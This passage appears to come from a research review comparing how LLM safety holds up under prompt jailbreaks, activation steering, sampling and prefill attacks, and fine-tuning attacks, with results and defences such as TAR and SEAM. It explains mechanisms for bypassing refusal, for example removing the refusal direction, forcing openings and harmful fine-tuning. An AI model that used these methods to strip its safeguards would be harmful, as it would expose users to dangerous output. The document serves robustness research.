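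A strong enough push towards refusal would stop an attack however it worked, so this result alone doesn't prove that the attacks share a cause. Ball and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lies along a direction for harmfulness. The altered vectors were much less effective on most models. On Vicuna 13B, for example, the average ASR after steering was 48%, compared with 2% for the original vectors. On MPT 7B, the ASR hardly changed, at 7% compared with 5%. The attacks that reduced the harmfulness signal most weren't the most successful. Suppressing this signal seems to be a large part of how many prompt attacks work, but not all of it.

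### Separate routes to the same failure

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller directions by training Llama-3.1-8B to refuse several kinds of jailbreak and measuring how its activations shifted. The largest component of the shift predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller components responded to features of the prompt such as fictional framing or role-play. One responded to prompts that set up an imaginary scenario and told the model to begin with a cheerful agreement, a pattern typical of PAIR, the automated rewriting attack. When the researchers removed this component, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused the other attacks. Removing the largest component eliminated all refusals.

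A model can have one direction that controls most refusals and still need separate features to recognise different attacks. The experiment probably encouraged this specialisation, because the researchers trained the model on named jailbreaks and examined only what it had learned from them. But developers also train on known jailbreaks, and this training can leave gaps. Pan and colleagues rewrote prompts to avoid the words that most strongly triggered refusal. After the model had been trained on 160 examples of each attack, PAIR attacks succeeded 5% of the time and the rewritten prompts 30%.

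Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. A harmful request could therefore get past the safeguards because the model fails to recognise the harm, or recognises it and answers anyway.

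In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that different jailbreaks suppressed different signals in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Successful role-play prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Successful PAIR prompts suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal strong, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. The PAIR result counts against the simple threshold account, since the model complied even though the refusal signal was active before the reply began. The role-play result differs from Ball and colleagues' finding that every type of jailbreak they examined, including role-play, weakened the harmfulness signal. The two teams used different models and measured different layers. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and are almost perpendicular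 by layer 27, so a measurement from a middle layer may not separate them.

The same team then trained models to activate both signals together on harmful requests. This reduced the average ASR across four prompt attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. A defence built on the internal signals can evidently help against several prompt attacks at once, but the team designed this one for attackers who can only write prompts. Bringing the two directions closer together could conceivably help an attacker who can steer activations, because removing one direction would then remove much of the other.

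*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether prompt attacks share internal features. The researchers applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and recorded the activations of five models at the last token of each prompt. They trained probes (small classifiers) on these activations to predict which prompts would succeed. On attacks of the kinds used in training, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers left one attack out of the training data and tested the probe on it, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often no better than guessing. Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, was an exception.

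The drop is evidence against a single, easily measured "jailbreak direction", but it doesn't rule one out. A linear probe learns both a direction and a cut-off along it. If a new attack shifts all its prompts the same way, the cut-off will be wrong even if the direction still separates successes from failures. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a wrong cut-off from a wrong direction. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features. When they used the probes to steer the models on direct harmful requests, a linear probe raised the average compliance rate from 21% to 28%, while a probe that could learn curved boundaries raised it to 41%. This suggests that a linear probe misses part of the mechanism.

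These experiments suggest that robustness is partly one property and partly many. Different prompt attacks interfere with different features, but many of those features feed into a small number of signals that control whether the model refuses. An attacker who can steer the model's activations can change those signals directly, without knowing which features a prompt attack would need to interfere with.

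### Would a shared direction make models rank alike?

Models can rank differently under two attacks even if both attacks act on the same refusal direction in each model. Suppose that model A stops refusing when its projection onto that direction falls by 5, and model B when its projection falls by 3. If a prompt attack and a weak steering attack each lower the projection by 4 in both models, A withstands both attacks and B withstands neither, so the ranking is the same under each. Now suppose that B's developer has trained it on the prompt attack, which lowers its projection by only 1, while A is unusually sensitive to that attack and its projection falls by 6. B now withstands the prompt attack and A doesn't, but steering still breaks only B, so the two attacks give opposite rankings.

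Model rankings will tend to agree across attacks only if the models differ more in their margins than in their sensitivity to each attack, which is probably more common among related models.

Removing the direction is an even worse way to rank models, because it sets the projection to zero however large the margin was. If the direction is well estimated, most models will fail, which creates a ceiling effect. Steering and prompt attacks may also weaken the same signal to very different degrees, which could explain why steering was so much more successful than a short suffix search on Llama-3.1-8B.

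Goyal and Daumé tested four models on the same jailbreak texts with and without steering. Llama-3.2-3B was the most resistant and Llama-3.1-8B the least, both before steering and under all five steering methods. Steering therefore didn't change which models ranked first and last, but this doesn't show that models that resist jailbreak prompts also resist steering. Four models would be too few to settle that.

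The evidence therefore supports a shared weak point within each model much more strongly than correlated robustness across models. A direct test would measure the margin of models from many families and check whether it predicts the ASR of several prompt attacks and of partial steering. This test would need a common scale for steering strength, because activations vary greatly in size between models. Joad and colleagues, for example, used a strength of 2.5 on Llama-3-8B and 100 on Gemma-2-9B to get similar refusal rates. One option is to set the strength as a fraction of the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

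## Decoding settings, repeated sampling and forced openings

Changing how a model's output becomes text often requires much less access than steering, which requires control of the software that runs the model's layers. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A program called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. Someone who controls the decoder can change the probabilities, draw many replies to the same request, or write the start of the reply and let the model continue.

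### Temperature

If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, the decoder picks it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, refusing with probability 99% or agreeing with probability 1%. The odds of refusal are 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so at a temperature of 2 they are about 10 to 1, and the model agrees 9% of the time. At 0.5 they are 9,801 to 1. At zero the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, and the model always refuses.

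If agreeing is the more likely opening, a higher temperature produces more refusals. The effect on a model's overall ASR therefore depends on the mix of requests. Decoders can also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p$ set to 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the 1% opening would never appear.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four small models at four temperatures from 0 to 1, drawing five replies at each temperature with different random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the twenty combinations of temperature and seed. On average, 7.8% of requests changed label between seeds at a temperature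 of 0, and 19.4% did at a temperature of 1. Yet the models complied least often at 1, perhaps because their replies became less coherent.

Many of these label changes were between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also added some noise. At a temperature of zero, Qwen2.5-7B gave word-for-word identical replies on all five seeds for 154 requests, but the judge labelled the replies to nine of those requests inconsistently.

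Models that refused more often weren't more consistent. Qwen3-8B refused 92.5% of the time, but 27.7% of requests changed label, compared with 78.5% and 18.4% for Gemma-3-12B. A model that complied with every request would be perfectly consistent but not safe. Larsen used no prompt attacks, so his results can't show whether models that resist them also refuse more consistently.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four prompt attacks, including the rewriting attack PAIR, against five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and didn't change which attacks worked best. The judge's temperature mattered far more. When a success required ten harmful verdicts in a row, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut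 the ASR of Crescendo, an attack spread over several messages, from 86% to 32%. With the judge's temperature at 0, requiring ten verdicts instead of one made no difference, so the inconsistency came from the judge, not the target model.

Some of these figures come from only ten harmful requests, so one changed verdict moves them by ten percentage points. The study was also designed to rank attacks rather than models. Its results do suggest that moderately changing the temperature is a weak attack, which would make it hard to rank models by their resistance to it.

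### Many tries at the same request

Repeated sampling can do much more damage. Suppose model A fulfils every harmful request with probability 1%, while model B always fulfils the same 1% of requests and never fulfils the rest. Both have an ASR of 1% on one try. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on request $i$, the expected ASR after $n$ independent tries at each of $R$ requests is

$$\text{ASR}_n = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

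After a hundred tries, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, for model A and still 1% for model B. A one-try score is the average of the $p_i$, so it doesn't measure how they are distributed across requests, which determines the score after many tries.

A company that hosts model A could set the temperature to zero so that every try gives the same refusal, but the replies may still vary. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at a temperature of zero. Haiku 4.5's replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time. And anyone who runs a downloaded copy can choose the temperature and the number of tries.

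Real models fall between A and B. In Larsen's experiment, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, about 13%, produced full compliance at least once in twenty replies. For the median combination in this group, an attacker would expect to need two tries. These results are closer to model B, with a minority of weak combinations and a majority that held up, although twenty replies can't rule out rare failures in that majority.

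A larger comparison comes from Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. As a baseline for their attacks, they sent each of 179 harmful requests to every model 115 times without any attack. They counted a success only when two judge models both rated the same reply as seriously harmful. They also split the replies into 23 batches of five and reported the batch with the highest ASR:

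| Model | Best batch of 5 tries | All 115 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.0% | 31.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 23.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 27.4% | 49.7% |

For GLM-4.7, much like model B, 110 more tries added almost nothing. Llama-3.1-405B behaved more like model A. Qwen3-4B did slightly better than GLM-4.7 on five tries but much worse on 115, and Llama-3.1-405B likewise fell behind Llama-4-Scout. Choosing the best of 23 batches inflates the five-try figures a little, but can't explain differences this large.

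### New replies or new wordings

An attacker with a fixed number of tries can spend them on new replies to the same prompt or on new versions of the prompt. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the two. He models the chance that a reply is harmful as

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

In a simple model with a temperature of 1, each reply succeeds with probability $e^{-(\alpha+\eta)}$ (capped at 1), where $\alpha$ is the request's base resistance and $\eta$ is a further barrier that varies between versions of the prompt. If $\alpha = 1.8$, a version with a barrier of 2.8 succeeds 1% of the time, and one with a barrier of 1 succeeds 6% of the time. A susceptible request is one whose barriers tend to be low. Sampling more replies to one version doesn't lower its barrier, so for the same number of replies, an attacker does at least as well on average by trying new versions.

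In the main experiment, Biroli made 100 versions of each of 400 harmful requests by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the input, and drew 300 replies to each version from Qwen2.5-3B. He then estimated the correlation between base resistance and susceptibility across the 400 requests. With Granite Guardian, a small IBM model, as the judge, the correlation was +0.48, so requests that were harder to get answered in general tended to be more susceptible to changes in the prompt. When the HarmBench judge scored the same 12 million replies, the correlation was −0.24, so the harder requests tended to be less susceptible.

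The negative correlation is more credible. Granite flagged 4.4% of the replies and HarmBench 0.3%. In an audit of 500 replies from a related run, people agreed with only 14% of Granite's positive verdicts but 79% of HarmBench's. The correlation was −0.18 when a reply counted as a success only if both judges flagged it. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was −0.22 with either judge.

The estimate is also sensitive to how the fitting method treats requests with few successes. For Llama-3.1-8B under Granite, an earlier method that left out requests with fewer than three successes gave +0.03, while a method that kept them gave −0.52. The most resistant requests produce few successes, so leaving them out can remove much of the relationship.

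The correlation compares requests within one model, so even a solid negative correlation wouldn't show that models which resist prompt attacks also resist repeated sampling. Random noise is also a crude stand-in for a prompt attack that someone has written or optimised. Biroli also tested changes to individual characters, but not paraphrases. He fit five models under Granite, and they seem to resist in different ways. Gemma-2-9B had the highest average base resistance and low barriers, while Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest base resistance and high barriers. But he chose the noise level separately for each model, so these figures don't come from equally strong attacks.

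In the formula, temperature lowers only the barrier, so a higher temperature should always help the attacker. In a follow-up on 30 requests, the success rate rose from 3.1% at a temperature of 0.5 to 9.8% at 1.5. Larsen found that models complied least at his highest temperature, which seems to conflict with this result, but his average included requests that the models usually answered. Biroli had picked prompts that succeeded no more than half the time, for which refusal was the more likely outcome.

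### Why a forced opening works

A prefill fixes the opening of a model's reply. This is especially effective if safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call shallow alignment. They found that making refusals more likely in those positions alone made a model with no safety training about as safe on ordinary tests as a safety-trained one. Ordinary tests therefore can't show whether a model has learned to avoid harmful answers or only to begin with a refusal.

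Researchers can locate the effect of training by comparing the safety-trained model $P$ with the original model $Q$ at each position in the reply. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

which is zero where training has changed nothing. Suppose training raises the probability of opening with a refusal from 30% to 99%. With only two possible openings, the divergence is 1.14. Suppose that after an agreeable opening, training raises the chance of turning back only from 2% to 5%. The divergence there is 0.016, about seventy times smaller.

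In this example, the safety-trained model gives a harmful answer with probability $0.01 \times 0.95$, or just under 1%. The probability of at least one harmful answer rises to 61% over a hundred tries, while a forced opening raises it to 95% on a single try. Suppose a second model opens agreeably 10% of the time but then refuses in 80% of those cases. Its probability of giving a harmful answer is 2% on one try, 87% over a hundred tries and 20% after a forced opening. The second model does worse than the first under repeated sampling but far better under prefill. Resistance to one decoding attack needn't imply resistance to another, because repeated sampling exploits the chance of a bad opening, while prefill depends on what the model does after one.

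A model with shallow alignment can still recognise harm after it has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of a reply. The model's activations at those tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly the further the reply had gone. This fits the evidence from steering that recognising harm and refusing are separate. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to use the reply's early tokens for defence by training the model to begin with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision that governs the rest of the reply.

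### Prefill across fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues tested 23 types of opening on 50 open-weight models, with five variants of each type for every request. On models that reason before they answer, they usually placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. The results below compare the 115 plain tries with the most effective type of opening:

| Model | 115 plain tries | Best opening, both judges | Best opening, one judge |
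|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6% | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 67.0% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% | 96.1% | 96.6% |

Three of these models gave harmful help on just one of the 179 requests without a prefill, but their attack success rates with a prefill ranged from 17% to 88%. Their near-perfect records on plain requests, even over 115 tries, barely predicted how they would respond to a forced opening.

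The two results do correlate across a wider range of models. The Spearman correlation between the plain-request column and the column for both judges is about 0.71 across 37 models, excluding the 13 base models, which have had no chat training. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that already answers most harmful requests will usually answer them after a prefill too. Many of the models are also closely related. For instance, the eight Llama 3 chat models all scored between 67% and 93% on plain requests and between 87% and 94% with the best opening.

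The ranking also depends on the judge. Qwen3-Next Thinking looks fairly robust at 32.4% when both judges must flag the same reply, but the best opening had an ASR of 87.7% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 97.2% with Qwen3Guard alone. The two judges must often have flagged different replies, possibly because this model tended to write the harmful material in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. With GPT-OSS-Safeguard as the only judge, the best opening had an ASR of at least 78% on every chat or reasoning model except the two GPT-OSS models, which left little variation to correlate with other measures.

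The wording of the opening mattered too. Across six large models, a generic offer to help had an average ASR of 19.6%, compared with 47.1% when the offer named the subject of the request and 73.7% for the most effective type of opening. If refusal depended entirely on the first few tokens, the generic offer should have worked much better. Models evidently can recover from some bad openings, and a low ASR may mean only that the tester used weak openings. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a custom opening that imitated the model's own reasoning raised ASR from 32.4% to 54.8%.

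Much of GPT-OSS-120B's resistance came from its reasoning. When Struppek and colleagues made the model skip that stage, its ASR over 115 plain tries rose from 0.6% to 29.6%, and the most effective opening reached 90.5%. The model had also resisted most of the prompt attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*. A tester who used only prompt attacks and openings placed in the reasoning might have concluded that the model was robust in general.

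Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three models whose weights other people had edited to remove refusal, a method related to removing the refusal direction while the model runs. The edited GPT-OSS-120B fulfilled 98.3% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct 91.6% and Qwen3-Next Thinking 78.2%. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore the least resistant of the three to edited weights, although it was the most resistant to openings placed in its reasoning. When GPT-OSS-120B skipped its reasoning, the three models ranked the same way under both attacks. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because only three models were compared and the edits may not have been equally thorough.

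None of these studies ran both prompt attacks and decoding attacks on the same varied group of models. Struppek and colleagues left combining prefill with prompt attacks to future work. Their prefill scores for 50 models already provide much of the data for a comparison. Another team could run several prompt attacks on the same models and requests, with the same judges, and compare the model rankings.

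## Fine-tuning attacks and the defences built against them

Fine-tuning changes the model itself and so can affect every reply, while a prefill changes only one. After enough further training, a model may answer plainly worded harmful requests without a prefill.

### How further training weakens refusal

A prompt attack searches for an input that makes a harmful reply probable, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps,

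$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D)$$

where $D$ is the new training data, $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and $L$ is usually the same prediction loss that taught the model to refuse. Each step makes the replies in $D$ more probable. Nothing in the formula protects behaviour that $D$ doesn't contain, and most fine-tuning data contain no refusals.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after brief LoRA training on general instructions or coding tasks. The same amount of training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions left the rate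 at 1.4% or less.

Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 versions. The type of data had a large effect on compliance but didn't fully determine it. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B, and repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by up to 26 points.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model more harmful. One explanation is that some of these examples train the model to answer prompts it would otherwise refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared training on 100 ordinary examples with training on versions that had the same harmless answers but prompts the model was more likely to refuse. In the most extreme version, the model refused 88% of the prompts before training. The higher the initial refusal rate, the more harmful the model became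 on other requests. The ordinary examples barely changed the harmfulness score (1.00 compared with 1.01).

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples disrupted refusal even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with safety training. The attack success rate (ASR) in that case exceeded 52%. The paper's explanation is that almost any change to the weights can do damage, and conflict with safety training makes it worse. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the training settings matter a great deal.

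The fine-tuning settings probably matter. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, one of the instruction collections that Cao and colleagues used, but with a learning rate a quarter as large, and they stopped early. The average attack success rate (ASR) of three prompt attacks rose by only 1.6 points. The original safety training matters too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found that ASR was up to 10.33% higher when the safety-training data resembled the later fine-tuning data than when it didn't.

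### Different attacks, different damage

In *No Two Devils Alike*, an early study of what fine-tuning attacks do inside a model, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, with ten training examples each. One set paired harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other taught the model a new identity. Each attack raised the average harmfulness of the model's replies from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

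Leong and colleagues divided refusal into recognising a harmful request, beginning a refusal, and completing it. Training on harmful answers greatly weakened the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in the model's upper layers, while the identity attack left that signal almost intact. Both attacks made the models less likely to begin a refusal, though through partly different components. They also damaged the models' ability to finish one. When the researchers supplied the first 50 tokens of a refusal, the attacked models still produced unsafe text about half as often as they did without those tokens.

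Two attacks that produce equally harmful outputs can therefore damage the model in different ways, and a defence that protects one stage might stop only one of them. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and later work has complicated the claim about recognition.

Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation as

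$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average classifier scores and $\sigma$ is their typical spread within each group. At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept 97% to 113% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the reply, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. The gap between the averages had shrunk to about 53% of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30, which accounts for most of the loss, since $0.53/1.30 \approx 0.41$.

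Harmless fine-tuning thus seems to leave the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but weaken its connection to refusal. Leong and colleagues measured only at the last token of the whole input, so fine-tuning on their harmful examples may have had the same effect. The model computes the first word of its reply at that token, so the drift that Cao and colleagues found there may result from weaker refusal rather than cause it.

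*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to displace the directions behind refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern after harmless training resembles what Chua and colleagues saw with role-play prompts, which suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning and some prompt attacks may therefore exploit the same weak connection between the two signals.

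If so, a model that fine-tuning has weakened should also become easier to attack with prompts. Pandey and colleagues tested this with six training sets and three automated prompt searches:

| Training data | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| General instructions | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Engineering | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Legal | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
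| Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Harmful set 1 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| Harmful set 2 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% |

Fine-tuning on the two harmful datasets raised all three attack success rates by 21 to 49 points and barely changed general ability. The rises after harmless training are too small to mean much, because the rates change in steps of about 1.25 points and the differences may come from only a few replies.

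*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found another link between prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks. Its attack adds the text of a jailbreak prompt to the harmful training examples. Prompts that worked better on a model before this fine-tuning also tended to make the fine-tuning attack stronger. The correlation rests on few data points, and it compares prompts within each model, so it can't show whether models that resist jailbreak prompts also resist fine-tuning attacks.

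### Twenty-one models under nine attacks

TamperBench, the benchmark from Hossain and colleagues, is much better suited to comparing models. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Two of its nine attacks fine-tune on harmless book text to imitate accidental damage. Three fine-tune on harmful examples, one with full training, one with LoRA and one with the examples translated into French. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises vectors added to the input, so it is the only one that targets the model's internal representations.

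For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings. They kept the most harmful version of the model that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability, the limit set by the benchmark. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the test, down from 59%.

A language model judged each reply for refusal, and for how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it was on five-point scales. The score for one reply is

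$$(1-f)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $f$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.88 therefore isn't an ASR of 88%, because a vague answer counts for less than a detailed one.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against refusal training. It averaged 0.84, and the other five attacks with harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. Larger size didn't help either. In a smaller test with harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8B counterpart scored 0.83.

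The six undefended models with seven or eight billion weights all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. This is strong evidence that none of them resists fine-tuning, but it says very little about which one resists best. Scores within a range of 0.04 have a standard deviation of at most 0.02. With 400 requests, chance error alone would be roughly 0.015, so the reliability of these scores could be no higher than

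$$1 - \frac{0.015^2}{0.02^2} \approx 0.44$$

A true correlation of 0.8 with a perfectly measured prompt test would then appear as 0.53 at most. If the six scores were spread evenly over the range, their standard deviation would be about 0.014, and chance could explain all of that spread. Taking the worst of more than 300 attempts per model adds to the problem, because a long enough search brings every model close to the ceiling. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that models differed more after plain harmful training than after the stronger jailbreak-tuning.

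### Resistance or poor answers?

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, generally lowered harmfulness after tampering in Qwen3 but raised it in Llama 3, though only slightly in the larger models. Both patterns held under a second judge.

The parts of the score help explain this. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the Qwen3-4B assistant refused 15% of requests and its base model 9%. The assistant's answers were also a little less specific and convincing (4.60 and 4.51, compared with 4.76 and 4.65). Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.76 for the assistant and 0.84 for the base model, matching the published scores. Llama-3-8B and its assistant version both refused 10% of requests, so post-training hadn't made the model more willing to help with harm, but it had made its harmful answers slightly more useful.

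Small models can look robust for the same reason. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused at similar rates. Any correlation across models of very different sizes will partly measure how well the models write.

The attack on input vectors had fairly mild effects on the 7–8B models. But a single run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so the researchers used one published configuration and didn't search for better settings. The comparison therefore can't show that models resist attacks on their activations better than attacks on their weights.

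### Models hardened against other attacks

Four of the five defended models in TamperBench were given extra training to resist prompt attacks or interference with their activations. One defence, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), simulates removing the refusal direction. After malicious tampering, each of the four refused about 9% to 13% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

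Contrastive representation learning (CRL), which groups the activations for harmful prompts together, shows most clearly that a defence can work against prompt attacks but fail against malicious tampering. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack success rate of an automated prompt search from 15% to 5%. On Llama-3-8B, its average score under malicious tampering was 0.85, the same as with no defence. It helped somewhat against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.26.

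In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) ran five fine-tuning attacks on each model and then tested it with a fixed set of prompt attacks. The average attack success rate was 72.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 84.8% for the same model with representation rerouting (RR), a defence that had made it resist prompt attacks before tampering. A plausible reason is that RR redirects activations without removing the model's underlying knowledge, so further training can undo the redirection.

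Hardening a model against one prompt attack may not even protect it against another. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) tested an 8B Llama model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. An attack generated by another AI agent succeeded 39.2% of the time against the hardened model and 11.5% of the time against the model it was built from. This comparison shows that a defence can coincide with a new weakness, but one pair of models can't establish that this is usual.

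### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues built tampering attack resistance (TAR) specifically against fine-tuning. It adjusts the original weights so that the model stays safe after each simulated attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ penalises harmful behaviour in the attacked model. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is meant to preserve general ability, and the two $\lambda$ coefficients set the relative weight of these terms.

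The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to block access to dangerous knowledge by maximising the attacker's training loss, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. When they rewarded uncertain predictions instead, the defence lasted for the whole simulated attack. For refusal, they used a loss that favours refusals over harmful answers. TAR lowered the average ASR after fine-tuning from 72.5% to 63.9%, but the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The researchers explicitly excluded prompt attacks from their threat model.

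SEAM, another defence, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the harmful loss changes the harmless loss by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$$

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and benign tasks point in opposing directions, so learning to give harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

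TamperBench also retrained and tested seven defences on three 8B models. Four, including CRL, changed the average malicious score by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Defences worked better against weaker attacks. When the attack used few training steps and little harmful data, a carefully tuned version of the defence Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, however, the score was at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. Since protection against mild fine-tuning didn't carry over to stronger fine-tuning, it is optimistic to expect it to carry over to a different attack surface.

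### Fine-tuning defences against attacks without training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested that expectation directly. They applied SEAM and TAR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tried a prefill and removal of the refusal direction. These are the ASRs on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, with each model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

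| Defence | No attack | Prefill | Refusal direction removed | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 47.4% |

SEAM gave little protection against removal of the refusal direction. TAR seemed to give a lot, although it had never trained against this attack. The prefill attack looks much weaker than removing the refusal direction, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers used one generic opening for the prefill, but counted removal of the refusal direction as a success if any of 96 variants worked on a request. Struppek and colleagues found that generic openings work far less well than specific ones. With a single variant of the refusal-direction attack chosen in advance, the ASR was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, about the same as TAR's rate with no attack.

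TAR lowered the model's MMLU score by 20.6 points. In TamperBench, a released TAR model scored about 18% on a harder test, while the undefended model scored 45%. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model also got more questions wrong. A less capable model will write less harmful material under any attack, so some of the apparent transfer may be due to general damage. That can't explain all of it, because the TAR model in TamperBench still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering, nearly four times the undefended rate.

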